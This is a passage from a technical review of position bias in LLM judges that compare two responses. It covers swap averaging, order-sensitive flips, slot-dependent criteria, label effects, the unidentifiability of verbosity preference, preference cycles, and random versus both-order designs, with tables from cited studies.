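where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Like the Bradley-Terry formula, it has no term for slots. To test the fit, the researchers checked how well the utilities predicted choices that they had held out.

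Order effects were rarer in larger models but didn't disappear. When GPT-4o had no clear preference across both orders, it often favoured the letter "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues suggest that a model defaults to one letter when it is indifferent but has to choose. Averaging over the two orders turns such a pair into a 50–50 split. Across many models, utilities fitted to averaged answers predicted held-out choices markedly better than those fitted without averaging, which the researchers consider strong evidence for their explanation.

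The better fit shows that a model can have order effects and still make choices that mostly follow a ranking, but not that the model was indifferent on the pairs that flipped. Because the utility formula has no slot term, any slot effect counts as misfit, and averaging removes that misfit whatever caused it. Averaging would also improve the fit for the biased judge in the table, even though the resulting 50–50 split hides a preference for x.

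The same problem affects the researchers' example of GPT-4o choosing between a car and different amounts of money. It chose the car over $1,000 in both orders and $10,000 over the car in both orders, but when the amount was $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. The researchers interpret this as indifference between the car and $3,000.

A constant slot bias could produce the same six answers. Suppose the model values the car at $4,000 and its preference for the money is ln(amount / 4,000). That gives −1.39 for $1,000, −0.29 for $3,000 and 0.92 for $10,000. If the model also has a slot preference of 0.5 for "A", only the $3,000 choice flips when the order is swapped, even though the model slightly prefers the car to $3,000.

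Testing more amounts and reading the probabilities of the two letters could distinguish these explanations. If GPT-4o is indifferent over a range of amounts, its averaged log-odds should stay near zero throughout that range. If a slot bias is overriding a preference, the averaged log-odds should rise steadily with the amount and cross zero at a single point.

Utility models also fit newer language models well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a mean held-out accuracy of 94.4% for seven models in four domains. But clear preferences on most pairs could produce that figure, whatever happens on the pairs that flip. Inconsistency also has sources other than order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that preferences remained inconsistent even with the prompt and the order fixed.

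### Reporting the disagreements separately

*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) left pairs with conflicting verdicts out of the average. In its benchmark, Lit2Test, a model gets four related papers and must propose a small experiment, including the result that would prove its hypothesis wrong. Four models each wrote 200 proposals, which made 1,200 pairs. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each pair once in each order and could declare a tie.

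Gemini chose the same winner in both orders on 950 pairs. The researchers called the other 250 *order-sensitive*, reported them separately and ranked the models on the 950. They argue that a reversed verdict shows the judge can't resolve the comparison, and that averaging would erase this information.

They are right that the average loses information. With letter verdicts, a pair whose verdict flips and a pair the judge calls a tie in both orders both average to zero. But their own category, as they define it, also combines reversals, pairs with a win in one order and a tie in the other, and pairs with two ties, where the order made no difference.

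Gemini also ran at temperature 1 with one run per order, so its verdicts on some of the 250 pairs would probably have changed on a rerun in the same order. The judge may also have a preference in a pair where its verdict reversed, because position bias could have overridden it. The 250 is therefore a count of pairs without a consistent winner, and the share due to position bias is unknown.

### A control for random variation

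Shaik and colleagues included the rerun that Lit2Test lacks. They measured the flip rates given earlier, 31.5% to 50.4% on JudgeBench, and also reran 100 preselected pairs in the original order. Every judge gave the same verdict on all 100 repeats, while swapping the responses changed between 19 and 47 verdicts per judge.

The table also shows how well three methods predicted flips on all 534 JudgeBench pairs, using only the judge's first run. Each score is the probability that the method ranks a random pair that flips above a random pair that doesn't, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

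| Judge | Verdicts changed by repeating | Verdicts changed by swapping | Verdict margin | Six external signals | Internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 of 100 | 47 of 100 | 0.577 | 0.578 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 of 100 | 19 of 100 | 0.657 | 0.668 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.743 | 0.776 | 0.850 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 100 | 43 of 100 | 0.518 | 0.508 | 0.621 |

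The repeats rule out random variation as the cause of these flips, but the judges may still have been undecided. They always took the most likely token, so a judge with probabilities of 51% and 49% would give the same verdict every time, yet a small change to the prompt might reverse it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording a prompt without changing its meaning altered 25% of majority outcomes. A second control could change the wording but keep the order, to show how many verdicts flip without a swap. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) describes a design that combines every prompt wording with both orders and repeats the calls, so that researchers can estimate each source of variation.

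Accuracy doesn't separate bias from indecision here either. In the original order, the judges agreed with JudgeBench's answer on 60–69% of the pairs whose verdicts didn't flip and 47–51% of those whose verdicts did. Guessing could explain the second range, but so could position bias. Exactly one of the two verdicts on a flipped pair is right, so if the correct responses are spread evenly over the two slots, accuracy in one order will be about 50% either way.

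If flips came only from near-even verdicts, the verdict margin (the difference between the judge's scores for the two verdict tokens) should predict them well. The margin predicted flips moderately well for Qwen3-8B and hardly at all for Llama. One reason may be that the judges wrote brief reasoning first, which tends to make the final probabilities extreme. Adding the judge's stated confidence, the difference in response length and the slot it chose improved the predictions only slightly, and not at all for Llama.

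The last column uses the judge's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, recorded just before the verdict. Shaik and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict flips. It predicted flips better than the external signals did for all four judges. The probes also scored between 0.685 and 0.853 on pairs from MT-bench without retraining. The activations therefore contain information about flips that the external signals don't provide. But a probe could be detecting that the two responses are similar, that the judge has a strong slot preference on this pair, or both, so its success doesn't show what causes the flips.

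### Five tests that separate the causes

The table shows what each test should find if only one cause is at work.

| Test | Bias that overrides a preference | Indifference settled by habit | Random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same order | Same verdict | Same verdict | Verdict changes |
| Offer a tie | Still picks the slot | Ties | Ties vary between runs |
| Average the log-odds over both orders | Clearly favours one response | Near zero | Near zero, with even odds in each order |
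| Compare identical responses | Picks the slot | Ties if it can, otherwise picks the slot | Slots vary between runs |
| Widen a known quality gap | Flips until the gap outweighs the bias | Stops flipping once it notices the gap | Disagreements gradually become rarer |

Repeating the same order is worthwhile even at temperature 0, because commercial services don't always return the same output for the same input. Ayyagari (2026) reran four judges ten times at that setting in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. On Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. For each change to a judge's set-up, Yorke reports how far the disagreement exceeds that between identical runs, much like the correction for swaps described earlier. Passing the repeat test doesn't rule out bias, since *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes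 judges that were highly repeatable but severely position-biased.

Offering a tie can change the result. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries, which *Utility Engineering* had also studied. GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included that option, but favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without it.

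This result supports the concern that forcing a choice can make an indifferent model look opinionated. But the countries' scores still differed after Khan and colleagues averaged over both orders, which would have cancelled a simple habit of choosing one slot. GPT-4o may have had weak preferences that it didn't express when it could answer neutrally.

Other evidence suggests that a tie doesn't prove the judge is indifferent. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 often gave two responses the same score when rating them separately. The researchers took 3,662 such pairs where their reference ranked one response higher and had GPT-5 compare the responses directly, with a tie option. It chose a winner 97.9% of the time, and its accuracy on these pairs was 78.5%.

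Ties also change how to read a judge's consistency. *mimeo* (2026) notes that the agreement expected by chance depends on how often the judge uses each verdict. A judge that ignored the responses and picked verdicts at random, with 80% ties, 10% wins and 10% losses, would agree with itself on 66% of pairs (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). If all three verdicts were equally likely, it would agree on 33%.

Verdict probabilities can show a preference that isn't visible in the letters alone. In the experiment described earlier, averaging them recovered a useful preference from many of Llama-3.1-8B's conflicting verdicts but added little for GPT-4o. That result describes whole sets of pairs, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular flip came from bias, indecision or noise.

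The last two tests work best together. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) wrote answers that each met a known number of checklist requirements. Three judges compared 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, and other pairs in which one answer met more. The judges saw every pair in both orders and could declare ties.

| Judge | Equal pairs: same answer wins twice | Equal pairs: same slot wins twice | Equal pairs: one win, one tie | Correct when one answer meets one more requirement |
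|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 94% |

All three judges called a tie in each of 40 comparisons between identical non-blank answers. Yet Llama picked the same slot in both orders on 58 of the 60 equal pairs, which its ties on identical answers did not predict. Gondara and colleagues found a similar difference with DeepSeek and Qwen, which usually called ties on identical responses but leaned towards the second slot on different ones.

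Llama and Qwen2.5-14B both often followed the slot when the two answers were equal, but they differed when one answer met one more requirement than the other. Qwen always picked the better answer on these pairs, so its slot preference must be weaker than its preference for a single requirement, and may only break ties. Llama did so 61% of the time. If it never tied and was right whenever its two verdicts agreed, its choice must have flipped with the order on about 78% of these pairs. Either the slot overrode its preference for the better answer or it didn't detect the missing requirement. When the gap was five requirements, all three judges were always right.

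Usami and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt. The model stopped choosing winners on equal pairs, but its success rate at a gap of one fell from 94% to 50%, with ties replacing correct choices. A prompt that encourages ties can therefore suppress real distinctions along with false ones. The study used only ten tasks, so its figures are better evidence of what these tests can distinguish than of how common each cause is.

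### Discarding flips changes the comparison

If a researcher discards flipped pairs because the cause of the flip is unclear, the remaining pairs will disproportionately be ones in which the judge strongly prefers one response. This happens because a pair flips when the judge's preference for a slot is larger than its preference between the responses.

Suppose a judge's preferences for chatbot X over chatbot Y on ten prompts are −0.6, −0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. With no slot bias, X wins seven of the ten. With a slot bias of 0.5, five verdicts flip when the order is swapped, and X wins four of the five that don't. With a slot bias of 1, only three verdicts stay the same in both orders, and X wins all three. X's win rate among consistent verdicts rises from 70% to 80% to 100% as the bias grows, although the judge's preferences haven't changed.

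The Lit2Test results allow a comparison on real data. In the table, the first model in each row is the higher-ranked one.

| Models compared | Order-sensitive, of 200 | Win rate without these pairs | Win rate with these pairs as ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 | 39 | 95.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16 | 97.8% | 94.0% |
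| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 | 39 | 88.8% | 81.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23 | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61 | 66.9% | 61.8% |

Discarding the order-sensitive pairs increases every lead and removes the most data from the closest contests, which are in the first and last rows. Those two rows contain a third of all the pairs but 53% of the order-sensitive ones. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds the same concentration among close pairs more generally, and argues that a well-calibrated judge would often be inconsistent on such pairs.

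Wang, Yuan and colleagues checked how much their ranking depended on these 250 cases. Counting them all as ties left the order of the four models unchanged. Awarding them all to the lower-ranked model reversed the order within the top two and within the bottom two, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still beat the other two.

Discarding flips also makes judges harder to compare. In *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), Claude 3 Opus was consistent on 74.6% of comparisons and Qwen1.5-32B on 23.5%. Discarding flips would leave about three times as many comparisons for ranking chatbots with Claude 3 Opus as with Qwen1.5-32B. Zhao and colleagues instead counted flips as ties, so every judge's ranking uses the same comparisons. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks a winner at random when the orders disagree, which gives the same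 result as a tie on average but adds noise.

Counting flips as ties has a cost too. If a share F of pairs flips and a chatbot wins a share c of the rest, its averaged win rate is

(1 − F)c + F/2.

The more often a judge's verdict flips when the two answers are swapped, the closer the win rate averaged over both orders gets to one half, so differences in flip rate can look like differences in preference.

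*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found a clear case in data from an earlier experiment, in which language models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions, its choice changed with the order on 72% of items, compared with 26% when other models had written them. In the averaged results, it chose its own descriptions 19.5 percentage points less often than other models', but among items where it made the same choice in both orders, it chose its own 1.9 points more often.

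The formula shows how this can happen. If Llama chose the model-written description on 90% of the items that didn't flip, its averaged share would be 80% with a flip rate of 26% and 61% with a flip rate of 72%. Averaging alone would then make Llama appear to dislike its own writing.

Discarding the flips removes that false difference, but it leaves only 28% of the items that have Llama's own descriptions, and these may not be typical. Żatuchin recommends recording the position in every trial and modelling its effect instead of removing pairs. That keeps all the data, but if the judge returned only letters, the statistical model must estimate the preference on a flipped pair from the judge's other choices.

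## Can order still influence the averaged preference?

Order can still affect a swap-averaged preference, even though the average is the same whichever response comes first. If the judge uses different criteria for the first and second responses, the average blends the two criteria and can include a preference that exists only because of the order.

### Different criteria for the two slots

Most language models process text from left to right, so they handle the first response without access to the second, but can compare the second with the first. A judge might therefore weigh length or detail differently in the two slots.

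Suppose the judge scores the first response with a function u and the second with a function v, so that f(x, y) = u(x) − v(y). Substituting this into the definitions of the two parts gives

a(x, y) = m(x) − m(y), where m = (u + v) / 2

s(x, y) = (d(x) + d(y)) / 2, where d = u − v.

The averaged preference is a difference of scores, as the Bradley-Terry model requires, and it is exactly independent of order. But the scores come from m, the mean of the criteria u and v that the judge applies in the two slots. If u and v differ only by a constant, the constant cancels and m gives the same ranking as u and v. If the gap between u and v varies between responses, the judge doesn't apply m in either slot.

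For example, let q be the quality of a response and L its length in hundreds of words. Suppose the judge rewards length only in the first slot, so a response scores u = q + 0.4L there and v = q in the second slot. The average is then m = q + 0.2L. Averaging halves the length reward but applies it to both responses, whichever order they appear in.

This can change the winner. Suppose x has 100 words, y has 300, and x is better by 0.3. With x first, the margin is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 in favour of x. With y first, the margin is −0.3 + 1.2 = 0.9 in favour of y. The averaged preference is (0.7 − 0.9) / 2 = −0.1, so y wins. If the judge scored both responses by its second-slot criterion, x would win by 0.3.

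The squared-error guarantee still holds here. The two single verdicts have a mean squared error of 0.80 against the true preference of 0.3, and averaging removes the 0.64 that comes from the slot. The remaining 0.16 comes from the length reward, an effect of order that averaging doesn't remove.

Suppose order adds an effect g(x, y) to the margin. Averaging removes the symmetric part of g and keeps the antisymmetric part, (g(x, y) − g(y, x)) / 2. It therefore removes a constant preference for one slot completely, but usually leaves at least part of an effect that depends on which response is in the slot.

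We can't tell from the averaged verdicts whether this has happened. The four judges below reward each hundred words differently, but their averaged preferences are identical on every pair.

| Length reward, first slot | Length reward, second slot | Length reward after averaging | s for x and y above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | +1.6 |

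Only the symmetric part distinguishes them, and a developer who stores nothing but the average has thrown it away.

### Checking whether the slot preference depends on the responses

If the length reward is α in the first slot and β in the second, the averaged preference contains (α + β) / 2 times the *difference* in length, and s contains (α − β) / 2 times the *total* length. We can therefore check whether α and β are equal by plotting s against the total length of each pair, or by fitting a line. A slope of zero means the judge rewards length equally in both slots. In the example, the slope is 0.2.

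This check needs no human labels because response quality cancels out of s, as long as it counts equally in both slots. Random variation between runs scatters the points more widely but doesn't tilt the line on average.

If the judge returns only letters, a researcher can add one term to a Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds(first response wins) = r(x) − r(y) + b + k(L(x) + L(y)).

Here b is a constant slot preference and k is the slope. The same method works for any feature you can count or score, such as the number of headings.

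Once k is known, subtracting k times the length difference from the averaged preference gives the second-slot preference, and adding it gives the first-slot preference. For the pair x and y, these are 0.3 and −0.5 respectively. The verdicts don't show which slot's criterion is right.

A slope also doesn't prove that length is the cause, since longer responses may have more formatting or more facts. On a bounded scale, a constant slot bias looks smaller on lopsided pairs, so it would appear to grow with length if long responses tend to be closer in quality. Using log-odds avoids this problem if the slot bias is constant on that scale.

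Comparing each text with itself offers another check. When both slots hold x, the margin is u(x) − v(x), so s(x, y) should be the mean of the margins for x against itself and y against itself. In the example, these margins are 0.4 and 1.2, and their mean is 0.8, matching s(x, y). The check is limited because many judges call a tie when the two texts are identical, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B did earlier.

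With four different responses, no identical texts are needed. If each slot has its own criterion, then

s(x, y) + s(z, w) = s(x, z) + s(y, w),

because each side is half the total of d over all four responses. If the two sides differ by more than noise can explain, the slot effect depends on how particular responses combine, and no single pair of criteria can describe it.

The spread of s roughly indicates how much order could influence the averaged preference. In this model, order contributes (d(x) − d(y)) / 2 to the averaged preference, while s is (d(x) + d(y)) / 2. For unrelated responses, the two vary equally. For similar responses, for instance when the prompt asks for a long answer, order's contribution varies less. The slot preference s of DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an estimated standard deviation of about 1.0 on a scale from −2 to 2. If different criteria caused all of that spread, order's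 contribution to its averaged preferences could vary nearly as much. But the spread could also have other causes, including the coarse five-level scale.

Few studies test these interactions directly. Mikhailov and colleagues found a stronger slot bias for relevance than for naturalness, but a bias that differs only between questions would still cancel in the average. They also found that judges chose the longer response more often than humans did, in 64.9% of comparisons against 60.2%. On overall quality, the gap was 9.1 percentage points when one response was at least twice as long as the other, and about zero when the lengths were similar. They analysed length and position separately, so these figures don't show whether length has a larger effect in one slot.

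Soumik (2026), which shares the title *Judging the Judges* with the earlier paper by Shi and colleagues, came closer to a test. Five judges compared 50 pairs, each with the same content in markdown (headings, lists and bold text) and in plain prose. Soumik initially put markdown in the first slot every time, so a preference for it could have been a preference for the slot. Soumik then ran all 50 pairs again with the positions reversed and reported the average, which removes any constant slot bias. Comparing the two sets of runs, with a separate estimate of the constant bias, would show whether formatting counts for more in one slot. The paper doesn't make that comparison, but Soumik released the individual verdicts, so others could still make it.

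### Is the preference for the slot or for the label?

In the usual prompt, a response that changes slots also changes labels. An apparent preference for the first slot can therefore be largely a preference for the name "Assistant A", as the renaming test with Claude-v1 showed.

*CalibraEval* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the four ways to combine slot and label, which the table shows for response x. In the table, "slot" is the judge's preference for the first slot and "label" is its preference for the letter A, both in log-odds. In the example, a is 0.5, the slot preference is −0.3 and the label preference is 0.8.

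| Slot of x | Label of x | Preference for x | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | a + slot + label | 1.0 |
| Second | A | a − slot + label | 1.6 |
| First | B | a + slot − label | −0.6 |
| Second | B | a − slot − label | 0.0 |

An ordinary swap uses only the top and bottom rows. Their average is 0.5, which is the correct preference for x. Half their difference is also 0.5. This judge prefers the *second* slot, but its stronger preference for the letter A makes the half-difference look like a preference for the first. Two runs can identify only the sum of the slot and label preferences. The position terms in *BayesJudge* are such sums, because the first summary is always "Assistant A".

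Four runs separate the slot preference from the label preference. The slot preference is half the difference between the average of the first-slot rows and the average of the second-slot rows, here (0.2 − 0.8) / 2 = −0.3. The same calculation with the A rows and the B rows gives a label preference of (1.3 − (−0.3)) / 2 = 0.8.

The four runs also show whether the preference between the responses changes when "B" comes before "A" in the prompt. If it doesn't, the average of the top and bottom rows, which have "A" first, should match the average of the middle rows, which have "B" first. In the example, both are 0.5. An ordinary swap always puts "A" first, so any such change would remain in its average undetected.

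If the slot and label preferences are both constant, they cancel in the average, so separating them makes little difference to someone who only wants the averaged preference. Separating them matters for finding the cause of a bias and predicting the effect of a new prompt. Renaming the responses could reduce a label preference, but not a slot preference.

Li and colleagues used three of the four combinations to correct judges without human labels. They fitted a curve that converts the judge's probability for a letter into a corrected probability and never reverses the ranking of two probabilities. They chose the curve to make the corrected verdicts agree as closely as possible across the three combinations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, agreement between combinations, averaged over three benchmarks, rose from 31.1 to 39.2 for Llama-3-8B and from 78.1 to 78.5 for GPT-4o,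 which was already consistent.

They also fitted the curve with one kind of swap at a time. The table shows agreement on RewardBench.

| Judge | No correction | Responses change slot and label | Responses change slot only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20.1 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 32.0 |
| Qwen-72B | 78.3 | 82.0 | 81.3 | 82.8 |

The paper treats the swap in the third column as a test of label bias and concludes that which swap is more useful depends on the judge's bias. The evidence for this is weak, because the two kinds of swap differ by less than a point for each judge and, according to the paper's equations, the supposed label swap also moves each response to the other slot.

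The curve uses only the judge's probability, so two pairs with the same probability receive the same correction, even if their responses differ in length. If the slot preference depends on the responses, the curve can't correct for that unless the difference happens to show up in the probability.

### Preferences that move with the response

Averaging over both orders also leaves in place any preference for length that is the same in both slots.

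*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) reported an early case in which GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders and still tended to prefer the longer answer. This tendency varied in strength between prompts, so no single length correction would have worked for all of them.

Formatting and tone have similar effects. Scores in Soumik's test range from −1 (the judge always chose prose) to 1 (it always chose markdown). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3-70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. Judging in both orders and counting conflicts as ties changed these scores by no more than 0.06. Markdown may be easier to read, which would make some preference for it reasonable. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough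 because the annotators agreed on only 53% of pairs.

Lukassen and colleagues measured both kinds of bias in the same typed decision models. Averaging over both orders removed the position bias and changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of that drop may be justified, because the rewriting could also have made the answers less clear.

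### Why comparisons can't separate quality from verbosity

If averaging doesn't remove a preference for long answers, a natural idea is to estimate it and subtract it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that comparisons alone can't provide the estimate. Its model is

log-odds(x beats y when x is first) = θ(x) − θ(y) + c(e(x) − e(y)) + κ.

Here θ is quality, e is 1 for an answer with added elaboration and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's preference for elaboration, and κ is its preference for the first slot.

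Adding any number δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting δ from c leaves the model's predicted verdicts unchanged, because the two changes cancel in every comparison. The two sets of values therefore cannot be distinguished by any number of comparisons. For example, if a terse answer has quality 2 and an elaborate one has quality 1, a judge that adds 1.5 for elaboration would favour the elaborate answer by 0.5. A judge with no preference for elaboration would do the same if the elaborate answer had quality 2.5.

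The position term doesn't have this problem because κ is in the symmetric part, while quality and elaboration are both in the antisymmetric part. The check for different criteria works for the same reason. Adding δ to quality lowers the elaboration reward equally in both slots, so the difference between the two rewards stays the same and can be measured.

The researchers confirmed the proof on 48 sets of verdicts. They moved c away from its best estimate, refitted everything else and measured how much the fit worsened. It worsened by 0.0000 nats (units of log-likelihood) in every set, even after they increased the number of comparisons 26-fold. Statistical software will still print a value for c if it uses a *prior*, an assumption about likely values made before seeing the data, but the prior then determines how the judge's preference divides into quality and elaboration.

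They also tested whether voting over both orders helps to find the best answers. Each set of 30 answers had five that were fully correct, and *recall* was the share of those five that the judge ranked in its top five. Averaged over five judges that preferred elaboration, recall was 0.61 both for a plain Bradley-Terry fit and after a majority vote over both orders. This tested verbosity more than position, because the plain fit already included every pair in both orders, so it had little position bias left to remove.

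Subtracting the part of each score that elaboration could predict raised recall to 0.85. This worked because the researchers had assigned elaboration independently of quality. On news summaries from the SummEval dataset, where longer summaries tended to get higher human scores, a similar correction lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.43. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and the feature reached 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the settings.

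### Pairing two versions of the same content

The same researchers then wrote a terse and an elaborate version of each answer and assumed that both had the same quality, so quality cancels when a judge compares them. The margin is κ + c with the elaborate version first and κ − c with the terse version first. Half the sum of these margins is κ. Half the difference is c, the antisymmetric part, which therefore measures only the preference for elaboration.

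The table shows how much the fit worsens when c moves up to one unit from its best value, which measures how well the data determine c.

| Contents, each in two versions | Versions treated as unrelated | Versions share one quality |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 0 nats | 30.8 nats |
| 25 | 0 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 0 nats | 172.7 nats |

Both columns use the same verdicts. The information comes from knowing which answers share their content, so the assumption that those answers are equal in quality is important. That assumption was reasonable here because the added clauses had no factual content, but real answers often get longer by explaining more. The method also requires control over how the answers are written, which a leaderboard for other companies' chatbots doesn't have.

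The design could also test whether the judge rewards elaboration more in one slot than in the other. Let α be the reward for elaboration in the first slot, β the reward in the second, and κ again the constant slot preference.

| First slot | Second slot | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | Terse | κ |
| Elaborate | Terse | κ + α |
| Terse | Elaborate | κ − β |
| Elaborate | Elaborate | κ + α − β |

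The first three rows are enough to find κ, α and β, and the fourth checks whether the effects add up. The two terse texts should be different wordings of the same content, as should the two elaborate ones, so that the judge doesn't call a tie just because the texts are identical. The study used a single coefficient for both slots, which assumes that α and β are equal.

### Preference cycles

Checking for preference cycles, in which a judge prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, can miss an effect of order. If a judge applies different criteria to the two slots, its averaged preferences have the form m(x) − m(y), and these never cycle. A leaderboard could therefore contain no cycles and still include a reward for length that order created.

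Slot bias easily produces cycles when each pair appears in only one order. Suppose x, y and z have scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, appearing first adds 1 to a score, and the judge sees x before y, y before z and x before z. Then x beats y by 0.4, y beats z by 0.4, and z beats x by 0.2. Averaging over both orders restores the correct ranking of z, y, x.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured cycles on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval. Two judges compared three chatbots' responses to each instruction. The researchers either averaged each judge's probabilities over both orders or used one random order per pair. The table shows the share of instructions with a cycle, calculated from the paper's counts.

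| Chatbots compared | GPT-4-Turbo, both orders | GPT-4-Turbo, one order | GPT-3.5-Turbo, both orders | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 5.5% | 21.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.0% | 8.1% | 22.5% | 19.5% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 7.1% | 22.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (March 2023) | 8.4% | 10.2% | 20.9% | 19.6% |

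Using both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44% on instructions with an order-sensitive comparison. Cycles were most common in the last row, where all three chatbots were close in quality. Using both orders slightly increased cycles for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose rates are near the 25% expected from coin flips. Coin flips would give that rate because two of the eight possible sets of three winners are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo seems to have had little consistent preference left after averaging cancelled most of its slot preference.

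Xu and colleagues suggest that some cycles remain after averaging because a judge may use different criteria for different pairs. For example, it might prefer x to y for accuracy, y to z for clarity and z to x for detail. A constant slot bias or different criteria for the two slots can produce these remaining cycles only through noise or rounding.

They point to cycles among instructions where all three comparisons kept the same winner in both orders. Their counts imply only two such cycles for GPT-4-Turbo, out of 1,138 such instructions across the four rows. When at least one comparison flipped, the cycle rate was 8.5%. They also found that cycles were more common when the judge's probabilities changed more with order, and concluded that position bias contributes to cycles.

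Close comparisons may explain part of the link between order sensitivity and cycles. A given slot bias in log-odds changes a probability most when the judge is nearly undecided, and noise most easily reverses small preferences. Order sensitivity and cycles would then rise together even if averaging had removed the slot bias completely. The prompt experiments also suggest that they have partly separate causes. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but produced more cycles, while allowing ties increased both.

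*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found inconsistencies of this kind in seven models on four tasks. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B had to choose which person a runaway car should hit. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The options had random labels, so a preference for one letter can't explain the pattern. The inconsistencies that remained with the order fixed don't by themselves exclude slot bias, which can produce cycles when every pair appears in only one order. The results pooled over both orders are stronger evidence, because a constant slot bias wouldn't violate the paper's test after pooling. The paper proposes that a model's choices mix several rankings, each consistent on its own, and that the mixture can cycle for the same reason majority votes can.

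## Can position bias be removed without judging every pair in both orders?

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls. A developer who only needs an average over many pairs, such as one chatbot's win rate against another, can avoid the extra calls by judging each pair once, with the two answers in random order. Removing the bias from each individual verdict with one call per pair is harder, because it requires either a good estimate of the judge's slot preference on that pair or a judge with no such preference.

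### Random order on more pairs

Suppose a developer can pay for N judge calls and wants to estimate the mean preference for chatbot X over chatbot Y. The calls could cover N prompts once each, with the two answers in random order, or N/2 prompts in both orders. Neither design favours either chatbot on average, so the better design is the one whose estimate varies less from sample to sample.

Let Var(a) be the variance of the judge's preference between prompts and v the noise variance of a single run. A single verdict, read as a preference for X, equals a + s when X comes first and a − s when Y does, plus noise. Because a coin toss decides the sign of s, the slot adds the mean of s² to the variance:

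variance with random order = (Var(a) + mean of s² + v) / N.

Using both orders cancels s and halves the noise, but covers half as many prompts:

variance with both orders = (Var(a) + v/2) / (N/2) = (2Var(a) + v) / N.

The noise contributes v/N in both cases, so random order gives the more precise estimate exactly when

Var(a) > mean of s².

A second call on the same pair, in the other order, removes that pair's slot effect, whereas a call on a new prompt averages out more of the differences between prompts. By the earlier estimates, the better choice varies among the judges of Gondara and colleagues. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a mean s² of about 1.2 and a preference variance of about 2, so random order would be better. Nemotron had about 2.1 and 0.7, so both orders would be better.

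With letter verdicts coded as +1 and −1, the mean of s² is the flip rate F, and the condition becomes F < (1 − m²)/2, where m is the mean preference. In a close contest, m is near zero, so random order is better unless the judge flips on about half the pairs or more. Suppose X wins 60% of the time after averaging and the judge flips on 30% of pairs. With 1,000 calls, the standard error of the win rate is 1.5 percentage points with random order and 1.8 with both orders. Using both orders would be slightly better for the panel of Awuni and colleagues, whose two orders disagreed on 55.4% of pairs.

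Judging a small pilot set of pairs in both orders can settle the choice. One run per order is enough, because noise raises the measured variance of a and the measured mean of s² by the same amount, v/2.

Random order also works better if X comes first on exactly half of the prompts instead of about half. A constant slot preference then cancels completely, and only variation in the preference between pairs adds to the error. Random order is then better whenever Var(a) exceeds Var(s).

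All this assumes that prompts are plentiful. MT-bench has only 80 questions, and once a judge has covered them all in one order, the best use of further calls is to judge the same pairs in the other order.

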